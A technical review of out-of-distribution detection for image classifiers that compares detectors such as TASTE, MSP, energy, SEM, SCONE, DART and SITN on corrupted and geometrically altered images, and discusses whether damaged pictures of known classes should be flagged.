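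If the training distribution p is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the model is f = x₂ − x₁, then the gradient of f is (−1, 1), its Laplacian is zero, and the gradient of log p is −x, so L_p f(x) = x₁ − x₂. If the distribution shifts so that its mean is m, the functional equals m₁ − m₂ and the expected log likelihood under p falls by half the squared length of m.

| Shift | New mean | Average output | TASTE functional | Expected log likelihood |
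|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Length 10 along (1, 1) | (7.07, 7.07) | 0 | 0 | −52.8 |
| Length 10 along (1, −1) | (7.07, −7.07) | −14.1 | 14.1 | −52.8 |

The expected log likelihood falls by 50 in both cases, but the functional responds only to the shift that changes the output.

An output can change and still be correct. If the correct answer is x₂ − x₁, this f is right everywhere, including where the functional is 14.1. But when Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on the unshifted data, its errors and the functional peaked in the same directions. The network probably extrapolated poorly in directions where the correct answer changes.

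A shift can also leave the average unchanged. If half the data move by 10 along (1, −1) and half by 10 in the opposite direction, the contributions of 14.1 and −14.1 cancel. Individual inputs still have unusual values of L_p f, so a detector that scores each input separately could find them.

### The MNIST experiment

Kozyra and Reinert tested the functional on shifted and rotated MNIST digits. They padded the images from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels so that the digit stayed in view when it moved. MNIST backgrounds are already black, so black padding leaves no visible border. A second network estimated the density gradient, and they subtracted the average value on training data to correct for errors in that estimate.

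Shifts left both accuracy and the TASTE signal almost unchanged. Rotations lowered accuracy and raised the signal steadily as the angle grew. Likelihood-based detector scores did not distinguish between the two.

The lack of response to shifts is largely built into the design of the two networks. The classifier shrinks its feature maps by averaging, which reduces aliasing, and then averages over all positions. The network that estimates the density gradient is purely convolutional and has no strides. If f is invariant to a shift and the estimated density gradient moves with the picture, then ∇f also moves with the picture, and the inner product of the two gradients stays the same. A true density gradient would not simply move with the picture, because MNIST digits are centred and an off-centre digit is improbable.

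Other networks can show the opposite pattern. The ordinary network that Mu and Gilmer tested classified 93.7% of rotated digits correctly but only 56.3% of shifted ones, so convolutional networks are not always robust to shifts. Mu and Gilmer chose the strength of each corruption to expose weaknesses, so these figures do not establish whether shifts are harder than rotations in general.

### Do geometric changes leave pixel statistics alone?

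Kozyra and Reinert write that the perturbations in CIFAR-10-P "often leave pixel-level statistics relatively unchanged". That is exactly true of a whole-pixel shift that wraps around the image edges, which preserves the mean, the variance and the power at every frequency. A quarter turn also preserves every pixel value and only rotates the power spectrum. Most other geometric changes alter the statistics.

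**Interpolation** blurs the picture. After a shift by half a pixel, each new pixel falls between two old ones, and the usual method averages them. This multiplies the power of a wave with f cycles per pixel by cos²(πf), so a wave that repeats every four pixels loses half its power and one that alternates from pixel to pixel disappears. A rotation puts the new pixels at varying distances from the old ones. Bilinear interpolation, which mixes the four nearest pixels, then preserves on average only about 44% of the variance of fine random detail.

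**Borders** lose image content and gain fill when an image is shifted or rotated. A sideways shift of three pixels with black fill turns 9% of a CIFAR-10 image black. For an image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, this raises the variance by about 25%, more than the 16% from Gaussian noise at severity 5. A 30-degree rotation leaves about 15% of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when the fill changed from black in training to mirrored edges in testing, or the reverse.

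**Scaling** changes an image's spatial frequencies. Enlarging a picture by a quarter turns a wave with ten cycles across the frame into one with eight. Shrinking it raises the frequencies, and any that exceed half a cycle per pixel cause aliasing unless a blur removes them first. Poor resizing can leave artifacts that a detector responds to. Tack and colleagues found them in a widely used OOD test set of resized LSUN scenes. When they resized the images correctly, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903.

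These side effects do not explain every response to a geometric change. Quarter turns involve no interpolation and no borders, yet Tack and colleagues detected quarter and half turns with an AUROC of 0.852. In the MNIST experiment, the signal kept rising up to a quarter turn, so blur from interpolation was probably not its main cause. On CIFAR-10-P, TASTE also responded to shifted images, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.68 for rotated ones. The image borders and the strides of an ordinary ResNet-18 may both have contributed to the response to shifts.

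## Should a detector flag a damaged picture of a known object?

Researchers give three answers. Some want a detector to flag every image that departs from the training images, including a blurred picture of a frog. Others want it to accept the blurred picture, because the classifier was trained on the class "frog". A third group wants the detector to flag the picture only if the classifier gets it wrong.

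The same detector can look good or bad depending on the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 5 of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and 30 of 100 corrupted ones. The classifier gets 40 of the corrupted images wrong. The detector flags 24 of those 40, and 6 of the 60 that the classifier gets right.

| What the detector should flag | Ideal number of flags on the corrupted images | How this detector does on them |
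|---|---|---|
| Every departure from the training images | 100 | Misses 70% of the shifted images |
| Only new classes | 0 | Raises false alarms on 30% |
| Whatever the classifier gets wrong | 40 | Catches 60% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct predictions |

This detector is poor at finding corrupted images but useful for avoiding errors. Without it, the classifier is right on 60% of the corrupted images. Of the 70 the detector accepts, the classifier is right on 54, or 77%.

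Lowering the threshold would help by some of these standards and hurt by others. Suppose the detector then flags 60 corrupted images, 36 of them misclassified. It catches twice as many shifted images as before and 90% of the errors, but the false alarm rate on damaged images also doubles, to 60%.

### Flagging every departure from the training images

A scratched lens or a failing sensor can affect every picture a camera takes, and the owner would want to know about the fault even if the classifier still labels the pictures correctly. CovariateFlow, the detector by Viviers and colleagues that models fine image detail, suits this kind of monitoring.

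*CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, checks images from new sources in a similar way. Its classifier was trained on HAM10000, a collection of magnified skin photographs. The check takes the classifier's internal features for 1,500 training images and finds the 64 directions in which they vary most. It then scores each new image by how well those directions reproduce its features, where 1 is a perfect match. The threshold is the score that 95% of held-out HAM10000 images exceed, which is 0.9426 at one of the two layers.

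*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts because these shifts can make a network's output unreliable. That reason does not apply to all damage. In tests by Patel and colleagues, changes in brightness barely lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would mostly flag correct predictions.

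Zhang and colleagues object to flagging damaged images for two reasons. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an odd-looking dog something new. Second, many systems withhold a prediction when the detector flags an image, which wastes the classifier's ability to handle damaged images. The second objection is more serious, but it depends on what the system does with a flag. For example, a monitor can alert a technician while the classifier keeps making predictions.

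Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, uses "anomaly detection" for detecting covariate shifts and reserves "OOD detection" for semantic shifts. By these definitions, CovariateFlow and a detector of new classes perform different tasks, and neither should be penalized for failing at the other's task.

A monitor can also try to ignore harmless changes. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method that looks for harmful covariate shift without labels. Detectron trains extra classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data but disagree with it on a new group of images. If the original classifier generalizes well to the new images, disagreement is hard to produce, so frequent disagreement suggests a harmful shift. The method works with fewer than 100 images, but its result applies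 to the group, not to single pictures.

### Accepting damaged images of known classes

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that treating covariate shift as a sign that an image is OOD contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data. In a full-spectrum test, the ID images include damaged or otherwise altered pictures of known classes. The detector has to accept these along with the clean images and still flag images of new classes.

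Their CIFAR-10 version counts three sets as ID: the clean test images, CIFAR-10-C, and 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The OOD sets include CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. A detector therefore cannot succeed by responding to noise, because a noisy picture of a frog is ID while a noisy picture of an apple is OOD.

Zhang and colleagues take the same view, but their formal definition of OOD doesn't quite match it. Under that definition, a distribution is OOD roughly if some region contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. Strong noise comes close to meeting that condition, since CovariateFlow's log likelihood separated noisy CIFAR-10 images from clean ones almost perfectly. In practice, Zhang and colleagues decide by class, so they count a blurry picture of a dog as ID.

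### How far detectors fall in full-spectrum tests

Accepting altered images makes the task much harder for existing detectors. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports large drops even for recent methods. The table combines some of its AUROC values with earlier ones from Yang and colleagues (the MNIST rows) and Zhang and colleagues (the "ImageNet, near" rows). The earlier values cover only near-OOD sets, while the other rows average over near and far sets.

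| Training data | Detector | Only clean ID images | Altered ID images included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, near | MSP | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| MNIST, near | Energy | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, near | SEM | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, near | MSP | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, near | MOS | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | Energy | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | ASH | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | RAS | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 0.88 | 0.59 |
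| ImageNet-200 | ASH | 0.91 | 0.67 |

MOS sorts the classes into groups and had the smallest drop in Zhang and colleagues' tests. ASH removes an image's weaker features and scales up the rest. RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's method, replaces the feature values with typical ones from training images but keeps their rank order. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

The MNIST results below 0.5 occurred because MSP and energy scored unfamiliar objects in a familiar style as more normal than digits in an unfamiliar style. The classifier learned from white handwritten digits on black, but more than half of the ID test images were colour photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The near-OOD sets contained letters and clothes in the same plain style as the training digits.

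For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report only full-spectrum results. On the near-OOD sets, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.72, energy 0.66 and ODIN 0.61. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.88 for MSP with only clean ID images, using the same type of network and the same two near-OOD sources. This suggests a drop of about 0.16 for MSP in the full-spectrum setting, though the studies differ in other details.

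The size of a drop also depends on how many altered images the test contains, because AUROC averages over all ID images. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test has 45,000 clean ID images and about 50,000 altered ones: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. MSP's AUROC is 0.76 on the clean images and 0.61 overall, which implies about 0.47 on the altered ones. MSP is therefore slightly worse than chance at telling altered pictures of known classes from pictures of new ones. ImageNet-200 uses all of ImageNet-R but only a fifth of the classes in the other sets, which may be why AUROC drops further there.

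Yang and colleagues designed SEM to cancel out the effect of image style. It computes

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ),

where a low value means OOD. The first term measures how common the image's features near the end of the network are among training images. The second does the same for the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, p(x) is the product of a content term and a style term, so the subtraction leaves only the content.

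SEM reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, only a little above MSP. On the digits, most of its near-OOD advantage came from the first term, which reached 0.87 alone and 0.88 with the subtraction. The subtraction mattered more on far-OOD sets, where it raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.70.

The style term alone scored 0.998 on the near-OOD digit test with only clean ID images, so a detector can do almost perfectly on that standard test without recognising any digits.

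### Accepting an image that the classifier gets wrong

Full-spectrum detection requires a detector to accept many images that the classifier mislabels. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test, a ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the clean images correctly but only 54.4% of all the ID images. With the set sizes above, that implies an accuracy of about 35% on the altered images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the altered images, even though the classifier would mislabel roughly two in three of them.

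Defenders of full-spectrum detection can reply that the classifier is at fault and needs better training. The results partly support this. Training with AugMix raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on all the ID images to 57.5%. It also raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.61 to 0.63 for MSP and from 0.61 to 0.70 for SHE, a detector that compares features with a stored pattern for each class. But the classifier still mislabeled 42.5% of the ID images, all of which a full-spectrum detector is meant to accept.

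### Learning to classify damaged images and reject new classes

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* treats generalizing to shifted data and detecting it as different problems with very different methods. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, train one network for both. Their method, SCONE, learns from labelled clean images and from unlabelled "wild" images that a system collects in use. The wild images are a mixture:

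P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic,

where π_c is the share of altered images of known classes and π_s the share of new classes. The training method does not know which image belongs to which part.

SCONE builds on WOODS, an earlier method that flags an image if its energy is above zero. WOODS trains the network to flag as many wild images as possible while accepting nearly all the clean ones. This works when the wild images contain only clean pictures and new classes. If they also contain blurred frogs, training raises the energy of those too. Higher energy means lower logits, so the network becomes less certain that the picture shows a frog and makes more errors.

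SCONE adds a margin η, a negative number, and solves

minimise (1/m) Σ 1[E(x̃ᵢ) ≤ 0]

subject to (1/n) Σ 1[E(xⱼ) ≥ η] ≤ α and (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ] ≤ τ.

Here x̃ᵢ are the m wild images, xⱼ the n clean ones with labels yⱼ, E the energy and ŷ the predicted class. The first line minimises the share of wild images that the detector accepts. The constraints allow at most a share α of the clean images to have energy above the margin, and at most a share τ to get a wrong label. WOODS is the special case with η = 0.

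The margin protects damaged images if their features stay close to those of clean ones. Suppose η is −5, so nearly every clean frog image has an energy below −5. If blurring changes the energy by at most 3, a blurred copy of such an image stays below −2 and the detector accepts it. The high logit for "frog" that lowers the energy also helps the classifier. Severe damage could move the features too far for the margin to protect the image.

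SCONE reached 84.7% accuracy on covariate-shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 52.8% for WOODS. In a test on MNIST, 30% of the wild images were corrupted digits and 40% were pictures of clothes. SCONE raised accuracy on the corrupted digits from 88.1% to 96.5%, while accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 98%. Both methods detected the clothes almost perfectly.

These gains depend on Bai and colleagues' assumption that the wild data contain the same kinds of shift as the test data. SCONE trains on the type of damage used in the test, although without labels for the damaged images, so its results are not comparable with those of a network that wasn't trained on the test corruptions.

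Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, consider shifts that build up gradually, such as nightfall or thickening fog. Their method is trained to adapt on a series of simulated shifts. After deployment, it updates only a small part of the network, using a few new images. These images need no labels, but the formal set-up assumes that they all show known classes. Meeting that assumption in practice would require first removing images of new classes, which is the detector's job.

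Fog or noise can affect pictures of new classes as well as known ones. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted both the ID and the OOD images at severity 5. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.75 on clean images to 0.62. On ImageNet, some detectors that rely on stored training features fell below chance, with ViM dropping from 0.88 to 0.30 and kNN from 0.76 to 0.38. More often than not, these detectors ranked corrupted pictures of known classes as less normal than corrupted pictures of new ones.

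Their method, DART, compares test images with each other instead. It keeps two running averages of the features, one for images that seem to show known classes and one for images that seem to show new classes. DART uses MSP to make the first rough split. It then assigns each image in a batch to the closer average and updates both averages, so they can adapt when the weather in the images changes. It does this at several layers because different corruptions disturb different layers.

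DART reached an AUROC of 0.89 on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 0.80 for the next-best detector. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images it reached 0.78, behind the 0.84 of OODD, which keeps a store of likely OOD features during testing. In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD, which helps DART because it has to estimate both averages. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced batches can destabilise DART, although it remained reliable with 1% OOD images after a suitable start.

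### Flagging what the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should flag the images that the deployed model cannot classify correctly, whatever the cause. A picture of a new class always qualifies, since all of the classifier's possible answers are wrong. A picture of a frog, whether blurred or clean, qualifies only if the classifier mislabels it.

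*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger and colleagues, 2023) and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin and colleagues, 2023) also judge detectors by the classifier's errors. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of OOD that includes both the input distribution and the model. Its method combines several detectors by checking how unusual each detector's score is among the scores of ID images, and it limits the probability of flagging an ID image by mistake.

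Under this approach, the set of images to flag depends on the classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 makes more than three times as many errors as the most accurate entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, so its detector would have to find more than three times as many images. Retraining the classifier could also change the same detector's results, which makes it hard to compare studies that use different classifiers. This dependence is useful for someone who runs one particular classifier, though, because that classifier's errors are the ones that matter. Researchers can still compare detectors by testing them on the same network and reporting its accuracy.

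A correct prediction can also be fragile. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, predictions often changed between neighbouring frames that look almost the same, so a network might classify one frame correctly and the next one wrongly. Under this standard, the detector should accept the first frame and flag the second. Testing on many images makes the average more reliable, but it does not show which correct predictions were lucky.

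### Which answer suits which use

Flagging every departure from the training data is useful for maintaining cameras and scanners and for checking images from a new supplier. A fault usually affects many images, so an operator can look at a group of them before acting. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that risks and remedies differ even between shifts of the same type, so a yes-or-no flag is often not enough. For example, removing noise might make a noisy image usable, but it would not sharpen a blurred one.

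Accepting damaged images makes sense for systems that search for new kinds of object in changing conditions. A wildlife camera looking for unfamiliar species should not flag a deer just because it is raining. Likewise, a medical system shared by several hospitals should not flag an X-ray just because it came from a different hospital. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays from a single Spanish image bank and counted chest X-rays from other sources as ID. MSP had an AUROC of only 0.22 against CT scans and bone X-rays, so it tended to rank those as more normal than the chest X-rays. SEM reached 0.97.

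Flagging likely errors makes most sense when a person can take over individual decisions, such as when a doctor reviews the cases that a classifier might get wrong. The doctor gains little from a flag on a slightly dark image that the classifier classifies correctly, but needs one on a clean image that it misclassifies.

Some systems need more than one of these detectors. A hospital may want to know whether its scanner has drifted and which diagnoses to doubt. It could run one detector for low-level changes and another that predicts errors, and send alerts from the first to a technician and from the second to a doctor.

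## How well do detectors do on the two sets?

Common detectors do only slightly better than chance on both sets. Kozyra and Reinert tested ten detectors, treating every altered image as OOD, and the average AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.63. The same detectors reached 0.71 to 0.85 on images from other datasets.

### The TASTE benchmark

The classifier in these tests is a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Kozyra and Reinert fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. All ten detectors use this network, and TASTE also uses the density gradient from a public diffusion model. Neither network was trained on OOD images.

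The ReAct detector caps unusually large feature values before it computes the energy. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PRO detector, which changes the input in small steps to find the lowest confidence nearby. The method assumes that confidence falls further around OOD images than around ID ones.

The CIFAR-10-C averages cover all 19 corruptions. The CIFAR-10-P averages cover 11 of the 14 perturbations (the ten main ones and shear). The other datasets are SVHN, Textures and three collections of scenes. The last column covers ten sets of adversarial images.

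| Detector | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P | Other datasets | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.852 | 0.355 |
| ASH | 0.625 | 0.612 | 0.850 | 0.361 |
| TASTE | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.765 | 0.614 |
| kNN+ | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.829 | 0.465 |
| MSP | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.803 | 0.358 |
| ViM | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.817 | 0.550 |
| PRO | 0.604 | 0.584 | 0.716 | 0.348 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.819 | 0.582 |
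| ODIN | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.764 | 0.490 |
| ReAct | 0.540 | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.598 |

The top five detectors on CIFAR-10-C score within 0.014 of each other, so their order means little. TASTE has the highest average over all 45 test sets, 0.630 against 0.608 for ViM, but this is because of the 10 sets of adversarial images. Without them, energy leads with about 0.65 and TASTE gets about 0.63.

TASTE has the lowest FPR95 on both sets, at 87% and 86%. Kozyra and Reinert elsewhere use "false positive rate" for clean images that a detector flags, so OOD is probably the positive class. If so, TASTE has to flag 87% of the clean images to catch 95% of the corrupted ones, while a detector that flagged images at random would have to flag 95% of the clean images.

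### What an average AUROC can hide

AUROC has a simple property that helps in reading this table. Suppose a test compares n clean images with several groups of OOD images, where group k has m_k images and an AUROC of A_k. That group forms n·m_k pairs with the clean images, and the detector ranks A_k·n·m_k of them correctly. Pooling all the groups therefore gives

A_pooled = Σ A_k n m_k / Σ n m_k = Σ m_k A_k / Σ m_k.

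If the groups are the same size, the pooled AUROC equals the mean of the group AUROCs. Every corruption in CIFAR-10-C has the same number of images, so a study gets the same AUROC whether it pools the corruptions or averages their results.

A pooled AUROC of 0.62 can thus come from very different detectors. One might get 0.62 on every corruption, while another might get 0.80 on 40% of them and 0.50 on the rest. ODIN's AUROC is 0.80 for contrast and 0.44 for Gaussian noise, so pooling those two corruptions would give 0.62, even though ODIN tends to rank noisy images as more normal than clean ones.

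FPR95 follows the same rule only when ID is the positive class, because the clean images alone then set the threshold. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold depends on the mix of OOD images. Suppose a detector separates one corruption from the clean images perfectly and is at chance on another with the same number of images. Its FPR95 is 0% on the first and 95% on the second, for a mean of 47.5%. To catch 95% of the pooled OOD images, it must flag all of the first corruption and 90% of the second. Because it is at chance on the second, it also flags 90% of the clean images, so the pooled FPR95 is 90%.

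### Results for each corruption

| Corruption | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | kNN+ | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Contrast | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Glass blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Fog | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
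| Elastic transformation | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JPEG | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Brightness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

ODIN's results vary the most of these six detectors. It is the best on contrast, fog, defocus blur and Gaussian blur, but falls below chance on all four types of noise. Its pixel shifts may be responsible, because they raise the top probability more where the network's output changes steeply. If the output changes more steeply than usual for noisy images and less steeply for washed-out ones, the shifts would make noisy images look more normal and washed-out ones less normal.

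TASTE gives almost the same results as MSP. Their AUROCs differ by at most 0.025 on each of the 30 corruptions and perturbations. This is probably because TASTE multiplies the density gradient by the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and the second gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. TASTE's score therefore depends on confidence, as MSP's does. Their FPR95 values can differ more. On rotated images, FPR95 is 73% for TASTE and 88% for MSP.

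Kozyra and Reinert do not report the classifier's accuracy on each corruption, which would help to explain the differences between rows. A substitute is the accuracy that the ResNet-18 of Patel and colleagues loses on each of the 15 main corruptions. Ranking the corruptions by this loss and by MSP's AUROC in these tests gives a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. MSP therefore tends to do best on the corruptions that most lower a similar network's accuracy. Fog fits this pattern worst, because it lowers that network's accuracy only a little but MSP's AUROC on it is 0.62.

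### Mild damage lowers the average

Many altered images produce nearly the same classifier output as clean ones, which lowers the AUROC of any detector that relies on that output. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a WideResNet-28-10 that correctly classified 96.2% of clean images and 69.8% of corrupted ones. If a detector for this network ranked every misclassified corrupted image above every clean one, but could not tell correctly classified corrupted images from clean ones, it would be excellent at flagging the classifier's mistakes. Its AUROC would still be only about 0.65 (0.698 × 0.5 + 0.302 × 1).

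MSP reached 0.71 on CIFAR-10-C in their tests, so the network must also have been less confident on many corrupted images it still classified correctly.

Detection gets easier as the corruption gets more severe. Tian and colleagues found that AUROC for motion blur rose with severity. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports the same trend on CIFAR-100-C for both a convolutional network (VGG16) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). *InFlow* (2021), which tested a normalizing flow on all 19 corruptions, argues that images at the mild severity of 2 still resemble in-distribution images. An average over all five severities therefore combines these mild cases with badly damaged images.

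### Geometric changes compared with the rest

Detectors that use the classifier should do relatively well on geometric changes if those changes mainly affect a network's invariances and the other changes mainly affect low-level statistics. CIFAR-10-P can be used to test this because the benchmark covers all five geometric perturbations and six others. The last column excludes the two kinds of noise.

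| Detector | Five geometric | Six others | Others without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.643 | 0.560 | 0.585 |
| Energy | 0.666 | 0.565 | 0.591 |
| kNN+ | 0.633 | 0.564 | 0.591 |
| TASTE | 0.633 | 0.565 | 0.590 |
| ODIN | 0.594 | 0.509 | 0.535 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.581 | 0.546 | 0.571 |

All six detectors have a higher average AUROC on the geometric perturbations than on the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But the perturbations are not matched in strength, which alone can produce gaps of this size. For example, MSP's AUROC for Gaussian noise is 0.63 in CIFAR-10-C and 0.51 in CIFAR-10-P, where the noise is much fainter. That difference is larger than MSP's gap of 0.08 between geometric and other perturbations. Without Gaussian noise, the gap shrinks to 0.06 for MSP and to 0.01 for Mahalanobis.

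The two groups' scores also overlap, since MSP gets 0.63 for motion blur but only 0.56 for tilt. Accuracy for each perturbation is missing here too, so rotated images may be easier to detect only because the network misclassifies more of them.

The results for translation fit poorly with the simple version of the hypothesis. Kozyra and Reinert call translations "largely benign" for convolutional networks, yet MSP scores 0.65 on translated images and energy scores 0.69, higher than either scores on tilt, scale or any of the six other perturbations. The classifier's strides may be one reason. If the ResNet-18 received the images at 32 by 32 pixels, halving the resolution five times would leave a single spatial position, so the final pooling layer would have nothing to average over.

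### Using the density gradient alone

Kozyra and Reinert also removed parts of TASTE to see what each contributes. One version drops the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives. Another leaves out the classifier and uses only the length of the density gradient.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P | Other datasets | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TASTE | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.765 | 0.614 |
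| Without the Laplacian | 0.610 | 0.590 | 0.760 | 0.626 |
| Length of the density gradient only | 0.636 | 0.579 | 0.445 | 0.534 |

Dropping the Laplacian changes little, because the density gradient from the diffusion model is much larger and dominates the sum.

The version without the classifier scores 0.636 on CIFAR-10-C, higher than any of the ten detectors, but it does worse than TASTE on CIFAR-10-P and falls below chance on the other datasets. Its FPR95 is also better than TASTE's on CIFAR-10-C (79% against 87%) and slightly worse on CIFAR-10-P (88% against 86%).

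This is what one would expect if CIFAR-10-C mostly changes low-level statistics and CIFAR-10-P depends more on the classifier, but the evidence is weak. Both AUROC gaps are less than 0.02, and the paper gives margins of error only for averages over all the test sets, where they are about 0.008. The comparison also covers each set as a whole, and the gradient's length may do worse on CIFAR-10-P because of the faint noise rather than the geometric frames. Separate results for the 11 perturbations would settle this.

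### Detecting damage that the classifier tolerates

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports a stronger contrast for its detector, SITN. SITN uses a generative model that turns random noise into images and can also run backwards. When the model runs backwards on a clean image, it should produce 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a bell curve. SITN measures how far the numbers depart from the bell curve and how strongly they are correlated, and flags the image if either result is unusual.

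SITN's average AUROC on the 19 corruptions was 0.85, with all severities pooled. The likelihood under the same generative model reached 0.59. SITN and the six detectors in the table of corruptions above did well on different types:

| Corruption | SITN | Range of the six detectors that read the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.97 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Pixelation | 0.95 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Brightness | 0.82 | 0.49–0.54 |
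| Elastic transformation | 0.74 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.58–0.80 |

JPEG compression leaves clear traces in the pixels, but the classifier is mostly robust to them. Detectors that rely on the classifier therefore pick up little change, which is why the values in the right-hand column are low. These results are much stronger evidence than the small gaps in the ablation for distinguishing changes in the image from changes in the network's response.

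SITN does better on elastic transformations than any of the six, perhaps because interpolation also blurs the image. The results do not support the idea that detectors of low-level statistics miss geometric changes.

### Different networks and different rankings

Tian and colleagues measured higher AUROCs on CIFAR-10-C than Kozyra and Reinert did, with 0.71 for both MSP and energy and 0.68 for Mahalanobis. They used only the 15 main corruptions, but that explains almost none of the difference, since leaving out the other four raises MSP's average in the TASTE benchmark only from 0.612 to 0.615.

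The classifier is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues used the ResNet-18 supplied with the OpenOOD benchmark, and MSP scored 0.91 on SVHN, 0.90 on Textures and 0.89 on Places365. With the briefly retrained network in the TASTE benchmark, MSP scored 0.80 on each. A better-trained network would probably raise the results on the altered sets as well. With Tian and colleagues' network, MSP scored 0.89 on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 on SVHN, but CIFAR-10-C was still the hardest test.

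They also examined which part of the network's output responds to damage. Each logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of a class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The gap between the largest logit and the average logit therefore splits into two factors:

max_j l_j − mean_j l_j = ‖z‖ · ( max_j ‖w_j‖ cos φ_j − mean_j ‖w_j‖ cos φ_j ),

where z is the feature vector, w_j the weights for class j, and φ_j the angle between the two. Tian and colleagues expected damage to shorten the features and new classes to change the angles. They trained a modified network in which both factors respond more strongly to unusual inputs:

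| Detector score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the features | 0.768 | 0.891 |
| Angle factor | 0.738 | 0.913 |
| Product of the two | 0.780 | 0.923 |

As expected, length detected damaged images better than angle did, and angle was better at detecting new classes. In an ordinary network, however, angle detected even motion blur better than length did, so the difference seems to come partly from the modified training.

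The best detector on one type of shift is often not the best on another. Of the six detectors in the TASTE benchmark on CIFAR-10-C, energy does best on nine corruptions, ODIN and kNN+ on four each, and TASTE on two. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found the same inconsistency with whole datasets. They compared MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis and a distance-based method of their own on 16 pairs of ID and OOD sets, none of them corruptions, and no method beat another on all 16. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the network trained on all the ID images, but on only 3 when it trained on a tenth of them. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to Mahalanobis's covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

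Two invented two-dimensional datasets show why detector rankings can reverse. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the two classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about the ID points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few stray training points. MSP then has an AUROC of 1, and the distance has an AUROC of 0.325.

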